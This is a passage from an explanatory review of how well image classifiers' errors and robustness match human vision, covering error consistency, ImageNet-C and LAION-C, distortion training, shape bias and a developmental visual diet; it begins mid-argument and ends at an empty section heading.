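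This explanation is plausible but not established. Contrast sensitivity concerns patterns at the limit of visibility, and most of what people see in a photograph is well above that limit. It also sits awkwardly with the results of critical band masking, in which Subramanian and colleagues found that people were most sensitive to noise between about 28 and 56 cycles per image. A blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of stripes by

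exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is their frequency in cycles per pixel. With σ = 2.5 on a 224-pixel image, stripes at 28 cycles keep about 15% of their contrast, and stripes at 56 cycles lose practically all of it. The best blur therefore removes most of the band that people seemed to need. The participants in the masking study had unlimited time, which may account for the difference, but nobody has yet tested the two results under the same conditions.

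### The trade-off between accuracy and consistency

Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because a model that is always right has an error consistency of 0. Part of the gain in consistency could come from bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's. Wolff and colleagues found that other versions of CLIP also tended to be most consistent with people when their accuracy matched the human level.

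They worked out the highest error consistency that any model could reach at each accuracy. Their calculation rewrites kappa as

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

where p is the model's accuracy, q the person's accuracy and r the share of images that both classify correctly. In the worked case above, this gives 2 × (0.61 − 0.56) / (1.5 − 1.12) = 0.26 again. Once p is fixed, only r depends on which images the model gets right, so the ideal model is right on the images that most people got right. (The exact calculation gives people slightly different weights, depending on their accuracy.) Repeating this for every possible p and combining the results over all the image sets gives a curve of best possible scores.

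The curve peaks at an error consistency of 0.674, where accuracy is 0.67. Consistency then falls as accuracy rises, reaching 0 at perfect accuracy. No model can therefore lead on both measures, and a ranking that combines them depends on the weight given to each.

The peak is far above 0.43, the average among people, because the ideal model can follow the majority. Suppose people tend to get the hard half of the images wrong and the rest right, but each person departs from this pattern at random on 10% of images. Two people then agree on 82% of the images, which gives a kappa of 0.64. A model that follows the pattern exactly agrees with each person on 90%, which gives 0.80. The average agreement among people is therefore a useful reference point, but not an upper limit for models.

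Three versions of ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, illustrate the trade-off. They differ in the image size used in the last stage of training. Jaini and colleagues report accuracies of 0.837, 0.798 and 0.639, with error consistencies of 0.197, 0.258 and 0.281 respectively. The least accurate version makes the most human-like errors. It is less accurate than people, so its higher consistency isn't simply a result of matching their accuracy.

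### Grading distortions by human difficulty

As with the severities of ImageNet-C, the levels of one distortion may not match those of another in difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to grade every level by how much harder it makes recognition for people. They first convert each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and then calculate

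difficulty score = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on undistorted images) / (standard deviation on undistorted images)

For example, if the average logit is 3 on undistorted images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and people are 73% accurate on the distorted ones (a logit of about 1), the score is −4. More negative scores mean harder images. The method puts distortions that look very different on the same scale, so it can show that a particular high-pass filter, a particular blur and a particular eidolon are about equally hard.

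Xu and colleagues applied this to the human data in modelvshuman and sorted the distortion levels into four groups, called reference, near, far and extreme. They leave out the extreme group because people do no better than chance on it. They also add a second measure, misclassification agreement, which records how often two observers choose the same label when both are wrong. Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer chose, and the two measures can differ. At 5% contrast, people agreed closely on which images they could recognise, but their wrong answers had little in common.

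Models rank differently on the near and far images, which a single average over all levels hides. On the near images, CNNs and models trained with language, such as CLIP, made more human-like errors than vision transformers. On the far images, transformers matched the language-trained models, and both made more human-like errors than CNNs. No model's errors agreed with people's nearly as closely as people's errors agreed with each other.

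Xu and colleagues suggest that CNNs resemble people on mildly distorted images because texture and shape still point to the same class there, and that transformers cope better with severe distortion because they depend less on fine texture. Their data don't test this directly. Grouping the images by human difficulty makes those in a group equally hard for people but not for the models. A CNN that is close to guessing on heavily blurred images will have low error consistency whichever cue it uses. For most distortion levels, the difficulty groups are also based on only four people's answers.

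## Checking whether a model has simply learned the distortion

A model may pass or fail a distortion test because of what its training images looked like, whatever cue it uses. If two networks both recognise cats by their outline but only one trained on noisy photographs, that one will probably do far better on noisy test images. Similarly, a network can pass a blur test because its training set contained blurred photographs. To separate the effect of the training images from that of the cue, researchers control what networks train on and then test them on familiar and unfamiliar distortions.

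### Networks trained on distorted photographs

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained nine ResNet-50s from scratch on the ImageNet photographs in their 16 everyday categories, about a fifth of the usual training set. One trained on ordinary colour photographs, and each of the others on a single type of distortion, such as blur, low contrast, rotation or noise, at strengths drawn at random from the levels used in the test.

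These specialised networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on. The distorted images therefore contain enough information to identify the objects, and a ResNet-50 can learn to use it. When an ordinary ResNet-50 fails on the same images, its training is the cause.

Training on one distortion rarely helped with others. It slightly improved accuracy on a few and reduced it on some. In the most striking case, a network trained on uniform noise scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels pure black or white, and vice versa. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, although the researchers compared them only informally and collected no human data for salt-and-pepper noise.

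This result is hard to explain by cues alone. Both kinds of noise hide fine detail and leave much of the coarse layout visible, so a network that had learned to recognise objects by what remains visible under one should cope with the other. Instead, the network seems to have learned to handle the particular statistics of the noise it was trained on.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on uniform noise and one other distortion. These did better than the specialised networks, but they also trained for twice as long, which may account for most of the gain. Finally, the researchers trained two networks on every distortion except one kind of noise. These networks did well on all eight kinds of image in their training sets but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, compared with 6.25% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise. The greyness and low contrast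 of the uniform-noise images can't explain the failure, because the training images included greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

### When noise training does carry over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. They tried several noise widths and tested the networks on ImageNet-C. The table separates the three noise corruptions from the other 12. The noise column is calculated from the paper's averages over all 15 corruptions and over those 12.

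| Further training | Accuracy on noise | Accuracy on the other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 42.3% |
| Noise at the five widths that ImageNet-C uses | 65% | 45.2% |
| Noise at a single, larger width (0.5) | 59% | 47.1% |

The network trained on the same noise widths as the test did best on noise and gained less elsewhere, as one would expect if it had partly learned the test. Training with stronger noise of a single width gave a smaller gain on noise but raised accuracy by almost five points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, none of which were in the training set.

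Rusak and colleagues also measured how much noise they had to add to a typical image before the network misclassified it. Training on Gaussian noise nearly doubled this amount for Gaussian noise (from 39.0 to 74.8) and for uniform noise (from 39.1 to 74.9). Training on one kind of noise can therefore make a network more robust to another, at least when both add a small independent value to each pixel.

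They attribute the poor transfer in 2018 to much stronger noise, but that is probably only part of the reason. After allowing for the reduced contrast of the 2018 images, only the three strongest of the eight uniform-noise levels exceed Gaussian noise of width 0.5 on a full-contrast photograph. The 2018 networks were also trained from scratch, and the specialised ones weren't regularly given clean photographs during training. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

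### Measuring how close training comes to the test

Many training methods use augmentations, or random alterations of the training images. To keep the test fair, researchers usually remove any augmentation that also appears in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this is not enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks whose augmentations shifted or warped the images did much better than an ordinary network, while those whose augmentations changed colours did not. The training method overlays several altered copies of each photograph, and overlaid copies of a shifted image look like blur.

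To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network, which turns each image x into a list of numbers g(x). They describe an alteration t by the average change it makes to those numbers:

f(t) = average over images x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest of many augmentations sampled from the method:

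minimal sample distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) over versions c of the corruption ‖

Suppose that g outputs only two numbers, that the corruption's average position is (4, 0), and that a method produces augmentations at (0, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 1). The minimal sample distance is 1, the distance from the corruption's average to (4, 1). The average of the three augmentations is almost 2.9 away, so comparing averages would make the method look much less similar to the corruption.

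Mintun and colleagues use the nearest point because a few similar training images are enough to keep error on a distortion low. When they trained networks on impulse noise and motion blur mixed in different proportions, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks whose augmentations were closer to the corruption made fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception. The measure also reflected less obvious similarities. For example, it placed glass blur close to a method that adds noise to square patches, since glass blur shuffles nearby pixels. A similar spectrum alone is a poorer guide, as networks trained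 on noise with the spectrum of fog did worse on fog.

If the gains come from training on distortions similar to those in ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that are different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and chose the ten farthest from the existing ones, including sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves. They called the new set ImageNet-C-bar and set its severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C (57.7% and 58.1%). The table shows how many percentage points each training method takes off the ordinary network's error.

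| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Photographs repainted in the styles of paintings | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise, the method of Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (alterations to a network's internal version of the image) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
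| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method had a higher error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had almost the same error on ImageNet-C but very different errors on ImageNet-C-bar. Of five robust networks that do not depend mainly on augmentation, three did better on ImageNet-C-bar, so it isn't simply a harder set.

A small benchmark can also mislead in the other direction. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would hardly have improved on the ordinary network. The distance measure is also imperfect, since it placed one of the new noises far from impulse noise although the two are conceptually similar. Still, AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their gains, so part of their benefit generalises.

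Robustness may depend on more than how closely the training augmentation resembles the test corruption. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that every augmentation method that sometimes produced images close to the originals improved overall robustness, while a style-changing method that never produced such images did not.

### The SimCLR control

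Augmentations can also make a new training method look better than it is. In self-supervised training, a network learns from images without labels. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for copies of different photographs. Researchers then add a simple classifier trained with labels.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 ordinary CNNs. On distorted images, most of the self-supervised networks did no better than the ordinary ones, but the three SimCLR networks were much more accurate on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images. On cue-conflict images, the SimCLR networks followed texture in 58% to 61% of their decisions, less than the other self-supervised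 networks. The researchers could not tell whether SimCLR did better because it learned without labels or because it was trained with unusually strong augmentations (random crops, colour distortion and blur).

In the 2021 study that introduced modelvshuman, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether SimCLR's gains on distorted images came from its augmentations or from learning without labels. They compared SimCLR networks of two sizes with networks of the same sizes, supplied by Hermann and colleagues, that had standard supervised training but used SimCLR's augmentations. Both kinds of network behaved the same on distorted images, so the augmentations had produced the gains, and learning without labels had added little or nothing.

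This control doesn't explain how the augmentations helped. SimCLR's colour distortion changes contrast, so its networks had probably learned to handle low-contrast images directly. Its augmentations don't include uniform noise or high-pass filtering, so the gains on those tests could come from a change in the cues the networks use, or from a hidden similarity between the augmentations and the test distortions, of the kind Mintun and colleagues measured.

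### Why web-scale training weakens ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C tests generalisation only if a network has not trained on its corruptions. That was easy to ensure when networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Li and colleagues attributed the similar scores of recent models to training on web images. To look for evidence, they searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words. They easily found similar pictures for all four groups of corruptions.

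*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) similarly describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because these corruptions are common in their training data. It tests only noise, blur and snow, which affect the models more.

Exposure to a distortion doesn't guarantee robustness to it, however. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* tests six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. Although such edits are widespread on the web, they changed the models' internal representations of images enough that the paper describes the models as generally non-robust.

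### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. It applies six distortions, each at five strengths, to 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 categories, producing more than 130,000 images.

| Distortion | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with a small photograph of similar average colour |
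| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, slightly bent vertical strokes |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares of a 14×14 grid lighter and darker |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars |
| Stickers | Covers the image with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs |

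The researchers set the strongest level so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance. At that level, the shapes cover 93% of the object on average and the stickers 92%.

Nineteen people classified 11,400 of these images, with 2.5 seconds to view each one. People in modelvshuman had only 200 milliseconds, so this comparison favours networks less. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest average of the models Li and colleagues list. They tested ViT-H, another large transformer, before and after extra training on the six distortions.

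| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | ViT-H | ViT-H after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
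| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Across all six distortions, EVA-G averaged 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for ResNet-50. The 2024 chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%, and newer models may well do better. Each participant classified images with only two of the distortions, so the "best person" column combines results from several people.

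The last column tests whether the distortions destroyed all the information that identifies the objects. If they had, extra training could not have helped. ViT-H gained about 10 to 43 points, so most of the images are solvable. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model uses cues that people don't, and they offer its scores as an approximate ceiling.

The LAION-C paper gives three reasons for thinking that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. Images like those in ImageNet-C are easy to find in LAION, models do much worse on LAION-C, and LAION-C is farther from LAION by the Fréchet inception distance (about 70, against about 40 for ImageNet-C). This distance compares the averages and spreads of a network's internal features over two sets of images.

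This evidence is all indirect. The search shows that ImageNet-C is familiar, but Li and colleagues report no similar search for mosaics or glitch effects, which artists post online. Images can be hard to classify because little of the object is visible, even if the distortion is familiar. The Fréchet distance is also larger for severe distortions. Together, the three results make a fair case that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, which is all that Li and colleagues claim.

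High scores on LAION-C are therefore better evidence of generalisation than high scores on ImageNet-C, but they don't show which cues a model uses. Li and colleagues intended the mosaic and sticker distortions to require a view of the whole image, and the vertical lines and glitches to destroy texture. Yet models beat people on stickers even when hardly any of the object is visible. Li and colleagues suggest that the models use the remaining background, but they did not test which cues the models use.

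The benchmark will also lose its value if developers train on it, and Li and colleagues ask them not to. *Back to Source* (2026) already uses the six distortions to test a method that keeps adjusting a model during the test, so the score partly reflects what the model has learned about the distortion along the way.

### Four checks and what their results mean

A researcher can train a network without a certain distortion or anything similar, then test the network on that distortion. If the network does well, it must be using something that survives the distortion, although the result doesn't identify what. If it does badly, the cue it relies on may be gone, or the images may be unfamiliar, as in the salt-and-pepper experiment.

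The held-out corruptions have to differ substantially from those used in training. In *BIRD* (2025), networks learn from other networks trained on the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions and are tested on the benchmark's four extra ones. Mintun and colleagues warn that these four are too similar to the main 15 to serve as an independent test. A stronger test also uses ImageNet-C-bar, as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) does with smaller images.

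When a new training method or architecture seems to make a model more robust, the comparison model should be trained with the same augmentations. If the advantage then disappears, as it did for SimCLR, the augmentations were responsible. Otherwise, something else contributed, such as the architecture, the learning objective or the amount of data. In either case, testing whether the model learned something general requires a distortion that was held out of training.

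Testing at several severities can help show whether a network relies on a cue or is just unfamiliar with the distortion. If it relies on the cue, its accuracy should fall as the distortion gradually weakens that cue. A collapse at a mild level, where the cue is still plain, suggests unfamiliarity. A gradual fall is weaker evidence of reliance on the cue, because stronger distortions are usually less familiar too. The range of severities also matters. In the *SwordBench* heat map for CLIP, Gaussian noise clearly harms accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4, so a test at severity 1 or 2 would have missed most of the effect.

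If training on noisy images helps only at the noise strengths used in training, the network has probably just learned what images look like at those strengths. If it also helps at other strengths, the network has generalised to some extent, though perhaps only to the same kind of noise.

The cleanest comparison is between two networks with the same architecture and training method, whose training images differ only in whether they include the distortion. If only the network trained on the distortion passes the test, that training explains its success. If both pass, training on the distortion wasn't necessary, and the test can help show which cues are sufficient.

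Such pairs are expensive to train, so researchers often compare existing models. Geirhos and colleagues did this and found that the amount of training data mattered more than the design, though a regression showed that the effect of extra data also depended on the architecture. This doesn't show whether large training sets help because they include the distortions or because models learn better cues from them. CLIP's training images are not public, so Geirhos and colleagues could only judge that it had probably trained on many greyscale and low-contrast pictures but few, if any, eidolons or cue-conflict images.

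## Testing whether the preferred cue explains robustness

New training images can change both the cue a network prefers and the distortions it withstands, and many researchers have assumed that the new preference causes the robustness. In the study that introduced the conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that noise, rain and snow easily distort an object's texture but leave its shape fairly stable. A network that recognises objects by shape should therefore cope with distorted images, which would also explain why people do. Recent papers such as *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) and *ODF-Net* (2026) still cite the result as a link between shape bias and robustness.

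### Training on repainted photographs

To train networks to prefer shape, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They used a fast style-transfer algorithm to repaint each ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline but takes on the painting's colours and brushwork. Because the painting has nothing to do with the class, texture no longer helps identify the animal. They made the conflict images with a different style-transfer algorithm, so a network could not do well on them just by getting used to one algorithm's output.

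Results from BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image, confirm that the repainting removed most of the useful local evidence. BagNet-9's top-5 accuracy was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted version. A full ResNet-50 trained and tested the same way reached 79.0%.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also did better than an ordinary one on noise, low contrast, high-pass images and eidolons, although it had not trained on these distortions. It did not do better on blurred images, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and the network had come to depend on sharp edges. On ImageNet-C, training on repainted and ordinary photographs together cut mCE (the average error relative to AlexNet's) from 76.7 to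 69.3. Error fell on 13 of the 15 corruptions and rose slightly on zoom blur and brightness.

The 81% shape bias and the mCE of 69.3 come from different networks. Gavrikov and Keuper later measured the shape bias of all the networks from this experiment and their accuracy on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. The table lists these figures beside the original mCEs.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | mCE | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Share of clean accuracy kept |
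|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21% | 76.7 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 54% |
| Repainted photographs | 81% | 77.3 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 66% |
| Both together | about a third | 69.3 | 74.6% | 46.9% | 63% |
| Both, then ordinary photographs only | about a fifth | 73.8 | 76.7% | 43.6% | 57% |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias had a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary network. The network in the last row had lost its extra shape bias but still had a better mCE than the ordinary one, so some of the benefit of repainted images remains without that extra bias.

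The share of accuracy kept fits the original claim better, because it rises with shape bias among the three networks trained on repainted photographs. But the network with the 81% shape bias finished its training without ordinary photographs, and its clean accuracy dropped to 60.2%. Dividing by this low figure makes the share look large.

### One change with two effects

Repainting makes texture useless as a cue, which pushes a network towards shape. It also shows the network every kind of object in unusual colours, contrasts and surface patterns, and such strong, varied augmentation can make a network more robust whichever cue it uses. Repainting could therefore increase both shape preference and robustness without either affecting the other.

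To tell these explanations apart, researchers look for training that changes shape bias without adding variety, or adds variety without changing shape bias much.

### Edge maps and stylised edges

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, did this with edge maps. They used a trained edge detector to turn each photograph into white contours on black, which keeps the shape and removes the texture. Each photograph gives only one map, so the maps add little variety. They also repainted the edge maps in the styles of paintings, and made blends that were half photograph and half repainted edge map.

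They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the ordinary one trained first on its special images, then on a mixture of those and ordinary photographs. All the networks classified about 87% of clean images correctly, so clean accuracy can't explain their differences on corrupted images. The next table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 conflict images, from which the shape bias is calculated.

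| First training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend of photographs and repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

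Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network. The drop in accuracy was larger with a ResNet-50 (52.2% against 58.0% for the ordinary network). The network trained on the blend was the most accurate on corrupted images, although only the ordinary network gave fewer shape answers.

Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs. It gave more shape answers, but it also gave more texture answers, so it was not more shape-biased by the usual ratio. Their main conclusion holds by both measures, because edge maps greatly increased the preference for shape without improving robustness, and the most robust network had only a moderate preference.

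Repainting the edge maps raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost ten points. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting is a strong augmentation that varies the appearance of images while keeping them close to natural photographs, and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product.

The edge-map result also has a weakness, because the network may have learned different ways of classifying edge maps and photographs. If so, its use of shape would not have carried over to corrupted photographs. Edge maps are so unlike photographs that training on both harmed accuracy. To prevent this, the researchers gave the edge maps only a hundredth of the photographs' weight in the second stage.

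The pattern did hold in a 200-class experiment. A network trained on edge maps and then on repainted photographs gave more shape answers than one trained only on repainted photographs (337 against 273 out of 880), but it was less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%). The ordinary network's accuracy on these images was 35.8%.

Mummadi and colleagues also asked how much an ordinary network has to change to become robust. They froze all its convolutions and adjusted only the scale and shift parameters of its normalisation layers, using images with one type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur and from 66.6% to 81.0% on frost. The same adjustment on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network therefore already contained features that could support both shape answers and robustness, but it gave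 them little weight. This is another example of the latency problem, and it means that a training method can raise either quantity by reweighting existing features.

### Thirty-nine augmentations

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, including brightness changes, weather effects, occlusion, noise and geometric distortion. They tested the networks on modelvshuman's 12 distortion sets (the noise group) and on its other five sets, such as sketches, silhouettes and conflict images (the style group).

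Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style group, where texture is missing or misleading and a preference for shape may well help. They usually did worse on the noise group, contrary to the original claim, which was about distortions of that kind.

Part of the gain on the style group comes from the scoring. The conflict images in that group are also used to measure shape bias, so a network that follows shape scores higher on both. The noise group doesn't have this problem. But the trend is a curve fitted to 39 networks, so it can't show the effect of changing shape bias alone.

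Some simple augmentations improved accuracy on both groups. Shifting the photographs sideways raised average accuracy from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise group and from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style group. The training sets with augmentation were twice as large as the baseline's, so longer training may explain part of these gains. Longer training can't explain all the differences between augmentations, since a network trained with a wavy "elastic" distortion scored 3.5 points below the baseline.

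### Comparisons across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper asked whether shape bias, frequency bias or the width of the critical band predicts how well 48 ResNet-50s, trained in different ways, generalise. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, on corrupted or naturally difficult ones, on drawings and other renditions, and under adversarial attack.

Shape bias did not predict accuracy on the corrupted and difficult images. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy first rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on renditions only. On ordinary photographs, networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate.

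Shape bias was only loosely related to accuracy on ImageNet-C. A network with a modern training recipe had a lower shape bias than the ordinary network (17% against 21%) but was more accurate (50.0% against 41.1%). The network with the strongest adversarial training had a shape bias of 72% but was 28.8% accurate. The most accurate network, at 59.5%, was trained with a combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, and had a shape bias of 52%.

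The other biases did no better as general predictors. A preference for low frequencies correlated with adversarial robustness but, across all the networks, with little else. Some ability to classify high-pass images was associated with better results on everything except adversarial attacks, but results levelled off or worsened as that ability increased past a certain point. Narrower critical bands correlated with better results on photographs and corruptions, though with many outliers. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains generalisation, but that some may be necessary for it.

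Three of their networks come close to a controlled experiment, and the result is more favourable to shape. All three trained on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 47.6% when the training label was the shape's class and 48.3% when both labels were used. When the label was the texture's class, accuracy was 41.8%, hardly better than with ordinary training. Varied images alone were evidently not enough to improve accuracy much, so the label mattered.

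This still doesn't show that using shape makes a network robust. Training a network to name shapes teaches it that surface appearance, which most corruptions alter, can change without changing the answer. Training it to name textures instead teaches it to rely on surface appearance. The three networks also had similar shape biases (28%, 20% and 26%), and the most robust one was not the most shape-biased.

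The relationship tends to be stronger in comparisons that mix architectures and training sets. Among the 43 classifiers that Heinert and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy on distorted images was 0.79. *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.61 across 326 models between shape bias and the share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C. The paper also compared groups of similar models that differed in one aspect of their training, and the results suggest possible reasons for the correlation.

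| Change in training | Shape bias | Share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on about 21,000 classes instead of 1,000 | 39% → 42% | 69% → 75% |
| Adversarial training | 29% → 72% | 66% → 62% |
| Training with language | 35% → 56% | 62% → 60% |
| Adding unlabelled images | 24% → 29% | 58% → 45% |

The two changes that raised shape bias most, adversarial training and training with language, did not improve robustness. A larger training set improved robustness and raised shape bias slightly. Since models with more training data tend to score higher on both, the amount of data could produce much of the overall correlation between shape bias and robustness.

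The study's ImageNet-C results for models trained with three modern recipes, called A1, A2 and A3, also look doubtful. These models kept only 4% to 6% of their clean accuracy, whereas Gavrikov and Keuper found accuracies of 41% to 51% for ResNet-50s trained with the same recipes. The most likely explanation is a difference in image preparation, which Gavrikov and Keuper warn often makes published robustness scores incomparable. The models also have a low shape bias (17% to 27%), so near-zero robustness scores for them would inflate the correlation.

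### The developmental visual diet

Newborn babies have blurred vision, see only faint colours and are not very sensitive to contrast. Their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images altered to imitate this development. The alterations followed three curves, for sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour, which they derived from measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. In their main version, each pass through the training set corresponds to two months of life. All the tests used sharp images.

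Blurring imitates poor sharpness, and mixing each image with its grey copy imitates weak colour vision. For contrast, the program splits the image into striped patterns with the Fourier transform and deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold:

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest pattern, t the simulated age in months, C the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are fixed settings. Suppose β is 0.0001, λ is 100 and C is 0 at birth. The program then deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. If C has risen to 0.9 at 200 months, the threshold is 20 times lower. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so this removes mostly fine detail, but it keeps strong detail, such as a long, sharp edge.

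On ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Three versions of the diet raised shape bias to 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The mildest also raised accuracy to 65.0%, while the middle version lowered it by 4.3 points. Lu and colleagues report the median shape bias over the 16 categories, which can differ somewhat from the usual pooled ratio. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers.

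The networks also became more robust. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of degradation at five severities. At high severities, the network trained on the middle version of the diet was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on losses of image quality such as pixelation. The gains on blur could come partly from familiarity, since the diet consists largely of degraded images. The gains on noise are more interesting because the diet contains no added noise.

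Several controls help to identify which part of the diet matters. Shape bias was 0.73 with contrast development alone, 0.41 with blur alone, 0.44 with blur and colour, and 0.85 with all three. Contrast was also the main source of robustness, while blur and colour helped mainly against blur and JPEG compression. Removing the ordinary blur augmentation, which all the networks received, made little difference to shape bias. Shuffling the stages of development lowered shape bias, so the order of the images matters as well as their content.

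These experiments are good evidence that the treatment of contrast causes both the shape bias and most of the robustness. They don't show that the shape bias causes the robustness, because each version of the diet changes both the training images and the preference. Deleting weak patterns could teach a network to ignore faint detail, which would help against noise whatever cue the network used. The shuffled diet could separate the effect of the images from that of the preference, since it keeps the same kinds of degradation but lowers the shape bias. If networks trained on it were as robust as those trained in the natural order, the extra preference for shape would not be needed for that robustness.

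Lu and colleagues tested networks on pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, arranged so that the whole forms the shape of a familiar object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and the network trained on the strongest version of the diet named it in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named it in 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on conflict images. A high score on conflict images therefore doesn't guarantee that a network uses the overall arrangement of an object. This means that studies in which shape bias fails to predict robustness are weaker evidence about whether using shape makes a network robust.

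### What an adequate test would need

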